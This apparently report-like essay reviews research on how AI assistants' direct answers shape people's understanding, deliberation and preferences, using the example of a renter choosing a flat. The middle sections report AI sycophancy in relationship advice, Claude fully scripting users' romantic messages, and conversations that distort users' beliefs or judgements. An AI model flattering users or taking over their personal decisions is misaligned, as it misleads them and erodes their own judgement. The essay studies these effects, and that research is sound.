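Spatharioti and colleagues did not measure understanding. Participants made each choice with the tool open, so they could have finished without remembering any car's length. The researchers also told them exactly what made one car better than another, whereas the renter has no such formula for choosing a flat. A flat can match the assistant's description in every detail and still be wrong for her, and greater factual accuracy alone cannot fix that.

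### Tests without the assistant

Take-home exam scores can be a poor guide to what students understand, because students may have used a chatbot. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a course at Brown University where the average was 96% on a take-home midterm on which AI was supposedly banned. The professor then moved the final exam into a supervised room, and the average fell to 49%. The 96% did not show what the class understood, though the size of the fall doesn't mean much, because many students dropped the course before the final and the exams may have differed in difficulty.

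Researchers at Stanford University collect papers on AI in education and look for those that can establish cause and effect. Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 such papers in a collection of 1,686 for the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in November 2026. The number is small partly because the screening was strict. Of the 868 papers new to the review, 201 were randomized trials or used a comparable design, but only 32 passed an automated first screening and then met the human reviewers' standards.

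The results depend a lot on how students used AI. When it did the work for them, they tended to do worse later without it. In an experiment by Barcaui, covered by Walker and colleagues, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but scored lower on a surprise test of the concepts. In a study of only 24 students, Chen and colleagues found that beginners who had ChatGPT write complete programs did well on the task but understood little of the code.

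When students used AI to learn something, the results were mixed, and some of them count against Melumad and Yun. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, using either generative AI or traditional resources. The AI group did better on a knowledge test, both straight away and a week later. On a later essay without AI, their style and clarity had improved but the overall quality hadn't. This is roughly what one would expect if AI helps more with learning facts than with using them. In another experiment, by Anand and Idan, 179 students, mostly in engineering, spent three days studying AI, and those with ChatGPT also scored higher on a knowledge test.

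An experiment by Cao and colleagues more directly challenges the idea that effort produces learning. They gave 199 college students practice tasks with feedback from a chatbot. Some students immediately got the correct answer and an explanation, while others got encouragement and hints before the answer. The students who got hints first reported more mental effort and scored lower on the test that followed, so extra effort evidently doesn't help by itself. But the immediate answers may have helped because students had already tried to produce their own, which a person who types a question into Google and reads the summary hasn't done.

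Deming read 75 studies, most of them randomized trials, and became more optimistic about AI in education. He counts 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, so he also checked the 14 studies with plans registered in advance and found almost the same proportions. But this count gives a trial with 20 students the same weight as one with several hundred, and it includes purpose-built tutoring programs that have little in common with a search summary.

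*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in the meta-analyses of these studies. Uniformly positive results should make readers suspicious, particularly when the better individual studies disagree this much.

### Whether people lose skills they already had

Most of these experiments test whether students learned a new skill, not whether they lost one they already had. To show that AI causes people to lose skills, researchers would need to measure people's unaided ability, have some of them use AI for months or years, and then measure everyone again without it. In Walker and colleagues' review, the delayed tests that showed gains came between three days and a week after the lesson. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't yet show whether gains last. A week is also too short to show that a skill has decayed.

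The studies that come closest are suggestive. Rismanchian and colleagues examined an online mathematics platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Students began to spend less time on practice problems written as text, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which they couldn't. On supervised tests, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. Comparing the two types of problem rules out many other explanations, such as a general decline in effort. But the researchers inferred that students were using AI rather than observing it, and the students were probably failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had.

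Gardella and colleagues had 22 novice and intermediate programmers work with either an AI assistant or a human partner, then repeat the tasks alone about a week later. Their performance fell more after they had worked with the AI. The study was small and covered only about a week, so it provides very little evidence about the effects of using AI every day for years.

There is even less evidence about people at work, though 12 of the 52 papers cover tools that teachers and other educators use in their jobs. In a trial in Türkiye by Sungu and colleagues, teachers with a general AI tool mostly used it to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with few changes. Their students became less motivated, and students of the weaker teachers learned less. The trial measured effects on students, so it can't show whether the teachers were losing their skills or the materials were just worse than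 what they would have written themselves. In Wharton Human-AI Research's webinar *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* (2026), Melumad discussed the loss of skills at work and was more concerned about passive use of AI than about AI itself. That is a sensible hypothesis, but experiments on gardening advice don't test it.

People had similar worries about calculators. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* argues that although calculators may have made people worse at mental arithmetic, our collective understanding of arithmetic probably didn't suffer, since the rules are exact and anyone can look them up. Language models, however, take over tasks that call for judgement, and users can't see how they arrived at an answer. The renter can rely on a calculator to divide her rent by her salary even if she forgets how, but if she never learns to judge a neighbourhood, she can't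 easily tell when an assistant has judged one badly.

### The feeling of having understood

In "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a reason why people might not notice such a gap. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some way to decide when they have thought about a question enough. Nguyen thinks they often stop when they feel that they have understood, which happens when ideas fit together and explanations come easily.

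Stopping an inquiry when we feel that we understand usually works, because real understanding tends to bring that feeling. But other things can produce it too. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which explain a confusing world with a single plot, and numerical scores, which make complicated values look simple and easy to compare. A person who has the feeling without the understanding stops inquiring too early, and is then unlikely to find the mistake because that would take more inquiry.

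Nguyen's argument fills a gap in the stopping model, because real renters can't calculate when to stop. They may well stop when they feel they have seen enough, and a fluent summary could bring on that feeling early. Nguyen was writing before ChatGPT existed, but others have had the same worry about its answers. Some of the people interviewed for *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, a study of public health, feared that confident, neatly organized answers would give users an illusion of knowing. They thought that answering in lists might make an incomplete answer look complete.

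Nguyen's argument explains what happens with AI summaries only if the summaries make people feel that they understand more than they do, and that feeling is what stops them from inquiring further. There is decent evidence that students' feelings about working with AI can differ from how much they learn. Walker and colleagues describe several experiments in which students enjoyed working with AI more, or found it less taxing, without learning more. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes another in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement with the material but then did worse on a test than students who had used traditional methods.

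The evidence that a false sense of understanding makes people stop is much weaker. Melumad and Yun's participants stopped sooner when they had a summary, but they also reported learning fewer new things. If a false sense of understanding had made them stop, they should have said they had learned a lot. They seem to have known they had learned less and stopped anyway, which looks more like saving effort than being fooled. Nguyen could reply that they thought there was little more to learn about growing vegetables, and the accounts of the experiments don't rule that out.

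The SUV experiments fit his argument better. People who got a wrong answer found it as trustworthy as a right one and didn't look further. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured doubtful figures red for some users. Among people who had asked for a full comparison of the hard pair, 15 of the 31 who saw colours then asked a useful second question, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw plain text. Both groups saw the same words, so making an answer look less settled apparently led people to keep asking. But the red also showed them that a number might be wrong, and a perfectly clear-headed person would have asked again too.

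A cleaner test would give people the same correct but incomplete account of a neighbourhood, in either polished or clumsy prose. The researchers would ask how well people thought they understood the place and let them read further for as long as they liked. They would then take the reading material away and ask people to judge a flat on a street the account never mentioned. If Nguyen is right about summaries, readers of the polished version should feel more confident in their understanding, stop reading sooner and judge the flat less accurately.

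## Deliberation: weighing reasons or handing the weighing over

Even if the renter judges the neighbourhoods perfectly, she still has to choose a flat. She has to work out how much a quiet street matters to her compared with a balcony or a shorter train ride, and knowing more about the streets won't settle that. In *Practical Reason*, the philosophers Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe this kind of deliberation as settling by reflection what one is to do. They add that it is practical in its results as well as its subject, because thinking about what to do can itself move people to act.

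Deliberation has five parts: raising options, finding reasons for and against them, weighing those reasons, deciding, and being able to answer for the decision afterwards. Answering for a decision means explaining it to someone who asks, such as a sceptical friend or oneself six months later. People rarely go through the parts in order. The renter, for example, found one of her reasons, the balcony, only because she was still looking at options.

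When she worked through the listings, she did all five herself. When she asked for a good flat within her budget and half an hour from her office, the assistant raised the options, found the reasons and weighed them, and she only had to say yes or no. If anyone asks why she lives on Mill Lane, she can repeat the assistant's reasons, that the flat is quiet, newly renovated and 22 minutes from the office. But she can't explain why she chose it over the flat with the balcony, because she doesn't know that flat exists.

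That isn't always a serious loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* points out that people in an emergency may do better not to reason. It also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that people often have nothing to say in defence of their moral intuitions. So people who decide for themselves can't always justify their decisions either, and it would be unfair to expect more of people who use an assistant.

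### Facts, advice, deference and delegation

How much of the deliberation the renter gives away depends on what she wants from the assistant.

| What she wants | Example | What she still does herself |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Which of these four flats is nearest a station?" | Weighs the reasons and decides |
| Advice | "Which would you take, and why?" | Weighs the advice against her own reasons and decides |
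| An expert judgement to defer to | "Is this damp serious?" | Accepts the judgement without checking it, weighs it with everything else and decides |
| Someone to make the decision | "Pick one and pay the deposit." | Lives with the result |

Deferring means accepting someone's judgement on a question because they know more about it, while delegating means letting them make the decision. A renter defers without delegating if she believes a surveyor who says a flat has serious damp, but takes the flat anyway because it is cheap. People delegate without deferring when they let a friend pick the restaurant because they don't care where they eat.

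The wording of a request doesn't show whether the user is taking advice or delegating the decision. If the assistant recommends Mill Lane and the renter weighs that against her own reasons, she has taken advice, but if she signs the lease because the assistant said so, she has in effect delegated the decision. A request that sounds factual can also involve weighing. To answer "Which areas are safe?", someone has to decide how much burglary counts compared with street harassment.

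*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, tries to separate requests for guidance from requests for information. It started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives, often in questions that began "Should I". More than half of these requests were about health or careers, and 12% were about relationships. The count leaves out requests for objective information, so it might well miss someone who asks for a good flat and lets Claude work out what "good" means.

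People act on the advice they get. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK residents for a randomized trial. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group said they had followed its advice, including 62% of those with the most serious problems. But 59.5% of a control group who had only talked to the chatbot about their hobbies also said they had followed its advice, which suggests that people say this fairly readily. The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with the chat about hobbies.

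People who often follow advice may have weighed it and agreed, or they may have handed over the decision. One way to tell the difference is to give worse reasons for the advice and see whether people still follow it. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. If they had been handing over the decision, the quality of the reasons shouldn't have mattered so much.

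### A doctor, a satellite navigator and a partner

Suppose a doctor recommends a knee operation. The patient has no good way to check whether it is likely to relieve the pain, so it makes sense to defer to the doctor on that. But whether less pain is worth three months off work depends on the patient's job, savings and love of hill walking. A doctor who says "I recommend surgery" answers both questions at once. A patient who replies "whatever you think" lets the doctor decide the second question as well, even though the doctor has no special knowledge of the answer.

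Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use medicine to make a similar point. A doctor controls access to treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, so the doctor's judgement could always displace the patient's. Whether this does harm depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's best interests as the patient sees them. Medicine deals with the risk partly by training doctors in ethics and treating patient autonomy as a central principle. The renter's assistant may give excellent advice, but it has no medical licence that could be revoked.

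A satellite navigator makes many more decisions than the doctor does, yet few people would worry about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* explains that philosophers disagree about whether practical reasoning can criticize a person's ends or only find the means to them. The driver can ignore that dispute because she has already chosen the destination. If she misses a turning, the device finds another route, and nobody will ask her to justify each turn. Sharma and colleagues say that people who have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars have lost a skill without losing any power over their lives.

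The price limit and maximum commute make the renter's request look a lot like an address typed into a navigator, but the word "good" leaves the destination open, as if the driver had typed "somewhere nice".

"Should I leave my partner?" is harder still. Relationship experts have no expertise in whether the user should want to stay with this partner, and the assistant has heard only one side. Advice can help, and so can facts, such as who would be liable for the rent. But delegating the decision would be very strange, because if the partner asked why the relationship was over, "the assistant recommended it" would be true but wouldn't answer the question.

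OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) takes the same view of a nearly identical question, saying that ChatGPT shouldn't answer it but should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. A direct answer may also be poor advice. Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. Someone who asks whether her partner is being unreasonable may just have her own opinion confirmed. In a stress test built from conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions.

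A rule against ever giving direct answers would be too strict, because a person whose partner is violent may need to be told plainly to get somewhere safe. Sharma and colleagues agree that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before efforts to support the user's own judgement.

### Handing over judgement in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is mainly an attempt to measure how often conversations with an assistant could undermine people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

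- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could lead the user to believe something false.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant.
- **Action distortion:** the user leaves decisions or actions that ought to express their values to the assistant.

In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might instead lead her to put the local economy ahead of nature, even though that isn't her real priority. Or she might see the forest accurately and care about it, but be short of time and let the assistant write a public comment that doesn't express her position. The assistant interferes with finding reasons in the first case, weighing them in the second and acting on the result in the third.

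To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. For value judgements, regularly asking Claude whether one is a good person counts as moderate, and trusting only Claude's ethical guidance counts as severe.

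Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases as about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. The overall rates are low partly because people use Claude for so much programming, where these problems rarely arise. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The 8% includes moderate cases, so it isn't comparable with the severe rates above, but it is more relevant to someone asking about their partner.

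The most common form of action distortion was complete scripting. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for people over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. The users mostly seemed to send what it wrote, then came back to ask what to say next. Stanford (2026) reports that Cheng, a researcher who studies sycophantic advice, thinks friction with other people can be good for a relationship and worries that AI makes it too easy to avoid.

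Sharma and colleagues grouped together about 50 cases in which people had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through. Many came back upset, and some regretted sending the messages, saying "It wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. Across the whole sample, the researchers found signs that action distortion had actually happened in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, and reality distortion in 0.048%, or about 720. They found no such signs for value judgements.

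These counts are probably too low, because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time, and people who regret a message may never tell Claude. People who have come to believe something false usually don't know it, and most of those in the reality distortion cases still held their new beliefs when the conversation ended. But regret doesn't prove that the assistant was at fault, since people also regret messages they wrote themselves. The study also has no comparison group of people who took the same problems to a friend, and many friends will call a boyfriend toxic after hearing one side of the story and then dictate the text message.

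The figures for potential need even more care, because they include some people who have lost nothing. A user who hands many decisions to Claude can score as severe even if the decisions suit them perfectly, and Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't harmful in itself. The ratings are also rough. They report that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases.

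To measure approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average in all three categories, so training models on such ratings could encourage more of them. Approval fell below average where there were signs that value judgement or action distortion had actually happened, but stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. The fall is less informative than it looks, because one of the main signs was that the user expressed regret, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to praise it.

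In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Anthropic stresses that these users asked for the answers they got, and that Claude mostly went along with them rather than steering them. The study shows that some people hand over very personal judgements and later wish they hadn't, but it can't show how many are worse off than they would have been without an assistant.

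### Conversations that add to the weighing

A person can also use an assistant to deliberate more than she would have alone. The renter could paste in her shortlist, argue for the balcony, ask what she has overlooked and change her mind more than once.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Soh and colleagues in which people did four days of career reflection activities, either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in an online journal. The people who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. Their doubt may be the right result of thinking seriously about a career for the first time, or the agent may have talked some of them out of good plans.

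To judge whether a change of mind is good, researchers need something to compare it with. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organizers ask a random sample of citizens for their views on some policies. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups with people who may disagree, and question competing experts. Finally, the organizers ask for their views again. If the process is fair, the change in views is a reasonable guide to what the public would think after considering the policies properly.

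Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with a total of 2,460 participants. The proposals covered 12 topics. Half concerned how AI chatbots should behave, and the rest were political, such as tax reform and fossil fuels. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each a topic and one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The others talked to it about travel, so that the researchers could detect any effect of merely chatting with an AI.

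On average, opinions moved in similar directions after the AI conversations and in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26). A significant result in one group and not in another doesn't by itself show that the two differ, and the travel group was only a third of the size. The six models had very similar effects.

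The conversations didn't bring people closer together, though. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations, it barely changed (up 0.03, p = 0.71). The overall spread of opinion narrowed in the polls and widened slightly with AI, although the widening wasn't significantly greater than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this. Another plausible reason is that a chatbot, unlike a fellow citizen, won't have to live with the policy.

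The Cosmos Institute, which helped to fund the work, published *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a plainer account of it by the same researchers. In it, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt admit that models could be moving people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, such as faulty arguments or a one-sided story. This is the main difficulty with treating the result as evidence of deliberation. The benchmark compares where opinions went, so if the models' answers roughly match the views that informed citizens come to hold, people who simply copied those answers would fit the benchmark as well as people who weighed every argument.

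Participants probably did some weighing themselves. They sent an average of 6.6 messages, though the study required only two, and the researchers had encouraged them to treat the model as a discussion partner. But this discussion makes the experiment a poor guide to direct answers, since someone who reads a summary at the top of a search page doesn't discuss it with the model. A better test would be to ask people afterwards to explain their new opinion and defend it against an objection they hadn't heard.

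### Public deliberation with AI

Deliberative polls are too expensive for most decisions because they need trained facilitators and careful sampling. Even well-funded ones rarely involve more than a few hundred people. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI could make deliberation possible for far larger groups by prompting people to reflect before they comment, sorting and summarizing thousands of contributions, translating between languages and keeping discussions civil. In their proposal, people still supply the opinions and reach the conclusions.

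Some of the evidence is encouraging. In an experiment by Argyle and colleagues, a model suggested more considerate ways to phrase messages in political arguments. The conversations improved without shifting people's views on policy. In a 2025 working paper, Enríquez tested a model that asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position without giving them new information. Their positions became less extreme. Their arguments didn't improve, so the change apparently came from getting better at seeing other perspectives. They also felt as much in control as people in the other groups. A system like this leaves users to find and weigh reasons themselves, whereas the renter's assistant did this for them.

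Enríquez and colleagues say that these tools have worked in well-designed settings, but that nobody has shown they work reliably elsewhere. They also warn that people who outsource their opinions to language models may end up with less coherent preferences and a weaker ability to reason for themselves. The long-term part of that warning is still mostly a prediction, because few studies have followed people's unaided abilities for more than a week. They also worry that, even if people keep these abilities, an AI system could produce agreement by persuading everyone, leaving citizens with a consensus but without having learned anything from one another.

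They propose that AI make information easier to get while people still do the slow work of weighing it. But some of the weighing happens while the information is being prepared. A model that condenses ten thousand comments on a housing plan has to select which ones to include, and Enríquez and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues showing that such summaries underrepresent minority views. A citizen who reads one may deliberate carefully without ever considering the views it left out.

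## Preference formation: finding out or settling what one wants

The renter has said she wants a short commute, but not how many extra minutes on the train she would accept for a sunny living room. She may not know. Economists and psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether people in her position have an answer to find.

### Revealed, discovered or constructed

The traditional view in economics is that people have a stable ranking of their options and reveal it when they choose. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, describe preferences in this sense as little more than a way of organizing people's choices. If the renter signs for Mill Lane when she could have had the flat with the balcony, she prefers Mill Lane. On this view, an assistant could give her false beliefs or fail to mention a flat, but it couldn't change what she wants.

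The economist Charles Plott proposed a second account in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) summarizes it as the view that each person has coherent preferences but doesn't always act on them when a task is unfamiliar. With enough practice and enough at stake, people's choices come to reflect those preferences. On this account, the renter has always cared about light, and she finds that out by standing in a dark living room.

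The third account is that people often form their preferences as they choose. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks many preferences are like the third umpire's pitches, especially when the options are important, complex and unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and homes.

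In the classic experiment behind this view, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents each. In a typical pair, the safe bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average. When people chose between the bets, they picked each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for, about 88% set a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of the people who had chosen the safe bet.

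If these gamblers had a ranking in their heads, choosing and pricing should both have revealed it. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Such reversals also occur outside gambling. In a study by Irwin and colleagues, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference this way.

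In 1979, Plott himself and David Grether tried to eliminate these reversals. They listed thirteen reasons the result might be irrelevant to economics, including that the experimenters were psychologists. They then designed an experiment to address these reasons, but the reversals persisted.

The best evidence for discovery comes from markets in which people face the same decision repeatedly. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, cite a 1996 experiment by Cox and Grether in which repeated auctions made reversals somewhat rarer and less lopsided. In their own experiment, 175 students bought and sold two lottery tickets over six rounds and learned the market price after each round. In the first round, the students asked considerably more for a ticket than they would pay for it. By the sixth, this gap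 had shrunk for individuals and was no longer detectable in market prices. Plott would predict this, since a ticket should be worth about the same to a person whether she is buying or selling it.

Six rounds of practice evidently fixed one kind of inconsistency but not the reversals. When Loomes and colleagues compared the students' selling prices with their choices, 59 of the 175 were inconsistent in the first round and 61 in the sixth.

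People's choices can also become consistent for reasons other than discovering what they want. Loomes and colleagues describe earlier auctions in which bidders moved towards the last market price, even though other people's bids should have had no bearing on what the item was worth to them. An observer might conclude from the settled bids that everyone had found out what they wanted, when some had only copied the market. Loomes and colleagues designed their experiment to allow for this.

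None of the three accounts has to cover every preference. It seems plausible that the renter would discover that she can't sleep above a bar, whatever she expected beforehand, but would construct a preference about how many extra minutes on a train more sunlight is worth. The casino experiment is better evidence about how she would make that trade-off than about how she would learn that she can't sleep above a bar.

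### Whether people come to like what they choose

Choosing may also change preferences. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate some objects, choose between two, and rate them all again. In experiments of this kind, people usually rate the chosen object higher the second time and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is that a hard choice is uncomfortable because the rejected option also had good points, and people ease the discomfort by adjusting their opinions.

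Chen and Risen pointed out a flaw in this design in 2010. Suppose a woman rates two paintings 6 out of 10, though she likes the first slightly more. She chooses the first and later rates it 7. She may have chosen it because she already liked it more, but the higher rating makes it look as if choosing it made her like it more. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies with the old design.

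Studies that corrected the flaw still find that choosing changes preferences. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants in all, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval from 0.32 to 0.49). It found no sign that unpublished studies with null results explained the effect.

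Alós-Ferrer and Granic ran a stricter test with real money and found no effect of earlier choices on later ones. They randomly paired a lottery with one that was obviously better or obviously worse, so whether participants took it didn't depend on their tastes. Participants then chose between that lottery and a new one, in eight such pairs. The 586 people in the main analysis picked the original lottery an average of 6.05 times out of eight if they had previously taken it and 6.02 times if they had rejected it.

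This result is strong evidence that picking something doesn't make people want it more, at least when the options are lotteries with clear payouts. But the first choice was deliberately easy, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that choices involving a trade-off might be different. In *Constructive Alignment*, a review of how preferences change, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude that choosing affects preferences mostly when they were already weak or uncertain. That describes a renter torn between two flats better than someone comparing a lottery with an obviously worse one.

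It may also matter who chooses. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot and colleagues in which people made a choice that was really arbitrary. They rated the chosen option higher afterwards if they believed they had picked it, but not if they believed a computer had. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* reports that choices between holiday destinations still affected people's ratings two and a half to three years later. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, this lasting effect also occurred only when people had chosen for themselves.

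If that is right, the renter might grow fonder of a flat she picked from four options than of one an assistant picked for her, but the evidence for this is shaky.

 

*Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* found no change in ratings after 44 people made a similar arbitrary choice. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found no difference in people's ratings of facial attractiveness two weeks after a choice task. A person who accepts a chatbot's recommendation may also feel that she made the choice herself, unlike someone who watches a computer pick at random.

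### Two flats and a change of mind

Suppose the renter tells the assistant that she cares about her commute and about light, and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Flat A is the one on Mill Lane, which scores 9 out of 10 for the commute and 3 for light. Flat B is the one with the balcony, which scores 5 for the commute and 9 for light. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives:

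- Flat A: (0.7 × 9) + (0.3 × 3) = 7.2
- Flat B: (0.7 × 5) + (0.3 × 9) = 6.2

The assistant names flat A. Before signing, she happens to view both flats, and afterwards she puts the weights at 0.4 for the commute and 0.6 for light:

- Flat A: (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 3) = 5.4
- Flat B: (0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 9) = 7.4

The ranking flips when the weight on the commute falls below 0.6, so a much smaller change of mind would have been enough.

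If she discovered the later weights, they were hers all along, and the recommendation was a mistake. The assistant did the sum correctly, but the weights she gave it were wrong. If she had signed without viewing anything, she would have ended up with a flat worth 5.4 to her instead of one worth 7.4.

If she constructed the later weights by walking around the two flats, the weight of 0.4 didn't exist when she asked for a flat, so the assistant couldn't have missed it. She might now be glad that she didn't sign for Mill Lane, but she couldn't say that the assistant had got her preferences wrong.

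Her change of mind looks the same whether she discovered her preference or constructed it. One way to tell the difference would be to imagine her viewing flat B on a wet evening instead of a sunny morning. If she would still have ended up near 0.4, discovery is the better explanation, but if the result would have depended on the weather, she was probably constructing her preference. It is also possible that her weights never changed and the viewing corrected a belief, because she had underestimated how dark Mill Lane was.

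The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that people whose answers do depend on the circumstances could often say which answer was more truly theirs. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman gives the example of people who don't save but feel that their "true self" wants to. He also accepted that people are sometimes dumbfounded and have no answer. Sugden doubted that people have such a true self to consult. If Kahneman is right, the renter could settle the matter by asking herself whether she trusts how she felt on the sunny morning or on the wet evening more, though she may trust neither.

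The assistant is still open to criticism on the constructed account. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that people have to construct preferences at least some of the time, and that the issue is whether they do so reasonably. Seeing two flats in daylight and sleeping on it is a more reasonable way to decide how much light matters than typing the first number that comes to mind. So a recommendation could cut a reasonable process short even if nothing in it was wrong.

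### The argument that direct answers leave preferences unformed

That worry can be put as a short argument:

1. Some preferences form through comparing options.
2. Direct answers reduce comparison.
3. So those preferences will form differently, or stay vague.

The first premise has decent support. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent, which needed their preferences on ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant got stuck on at least one feature and asked for examples or an explanation. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation.

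The study was small, and any written preference counted, so some people may have typed something just to move on. It also doesn't show that comparison is always necessary, because an explanation often worked without examples. Studies described by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2015) found that people who had tried a wider range of beers were better at identifying good ones in a blind tasting. This also fits the premise, although people who are good at telling beers apart may seek out more of them.

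In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) show how people can stop discovering their preferences before they know them all. They had 646 people spend a budget on imaginary fruits, each worth a fixed amount of money to that person. Participants started with a rough guess at each fruit's value and learned the true value only by buying it. Most people learned most of the values, but they tried fewer new fruits over time and ended up too pessimistic about the ones they had never tried. This happened because they corrected overestimates by buying the fruit, but avoided the fruits they underestimated and so never learned their value.

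The researchers assigned the values, so the experiment can't show that real people have existing tastes to discover. But it does show that someone with such tastes can settle into a routine without discovering them. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) derives the same possibility mathematically. For example, a renter who assumes she wouldn't use a balcony may never view a flat that has one. An assistant could make this worse by accepting her assumption, or fix it by recommending a flat with a balcony anyway.

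The second premise holds when a single recommendation arrives before the person has looked at anything. It is less true when she has already gone through the listings and then asks which flats to view, and browsing records suggest this order is common. A generated set of four flats also gives her something to compare, and she may look at four more carefully than she would a dozen.

If comparing options shapes a preference, then comparing less will probably change how the preference forms, though not necessarily for the worse. Whether the preference stays vague depends on what happens after the choice. A renter who takes Mill Lane unseen will learn a lot about how much she values light during her first winter there, but by then she will have signed the lease.

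### Good enough, too small to matter, or talked through

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people look for a satisfactory option rather than the best one, which he called satisficing. On this view, the renter may not need precise preferences. If any flat that scores 5 or more will do, Mill Lane qualifies under both her original weights (7.2) and her later ones (5.4), so she can take it without finding out which weights are right.

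This is a good reply when the options are well above her standard. But if her standard is 6, Mill Lane passes with the first set of weights and fails with the second. Satisficing means she doesn't have to find the best flat but, like the stopping model for search, it only works if she has a rough idea of what she cares about.

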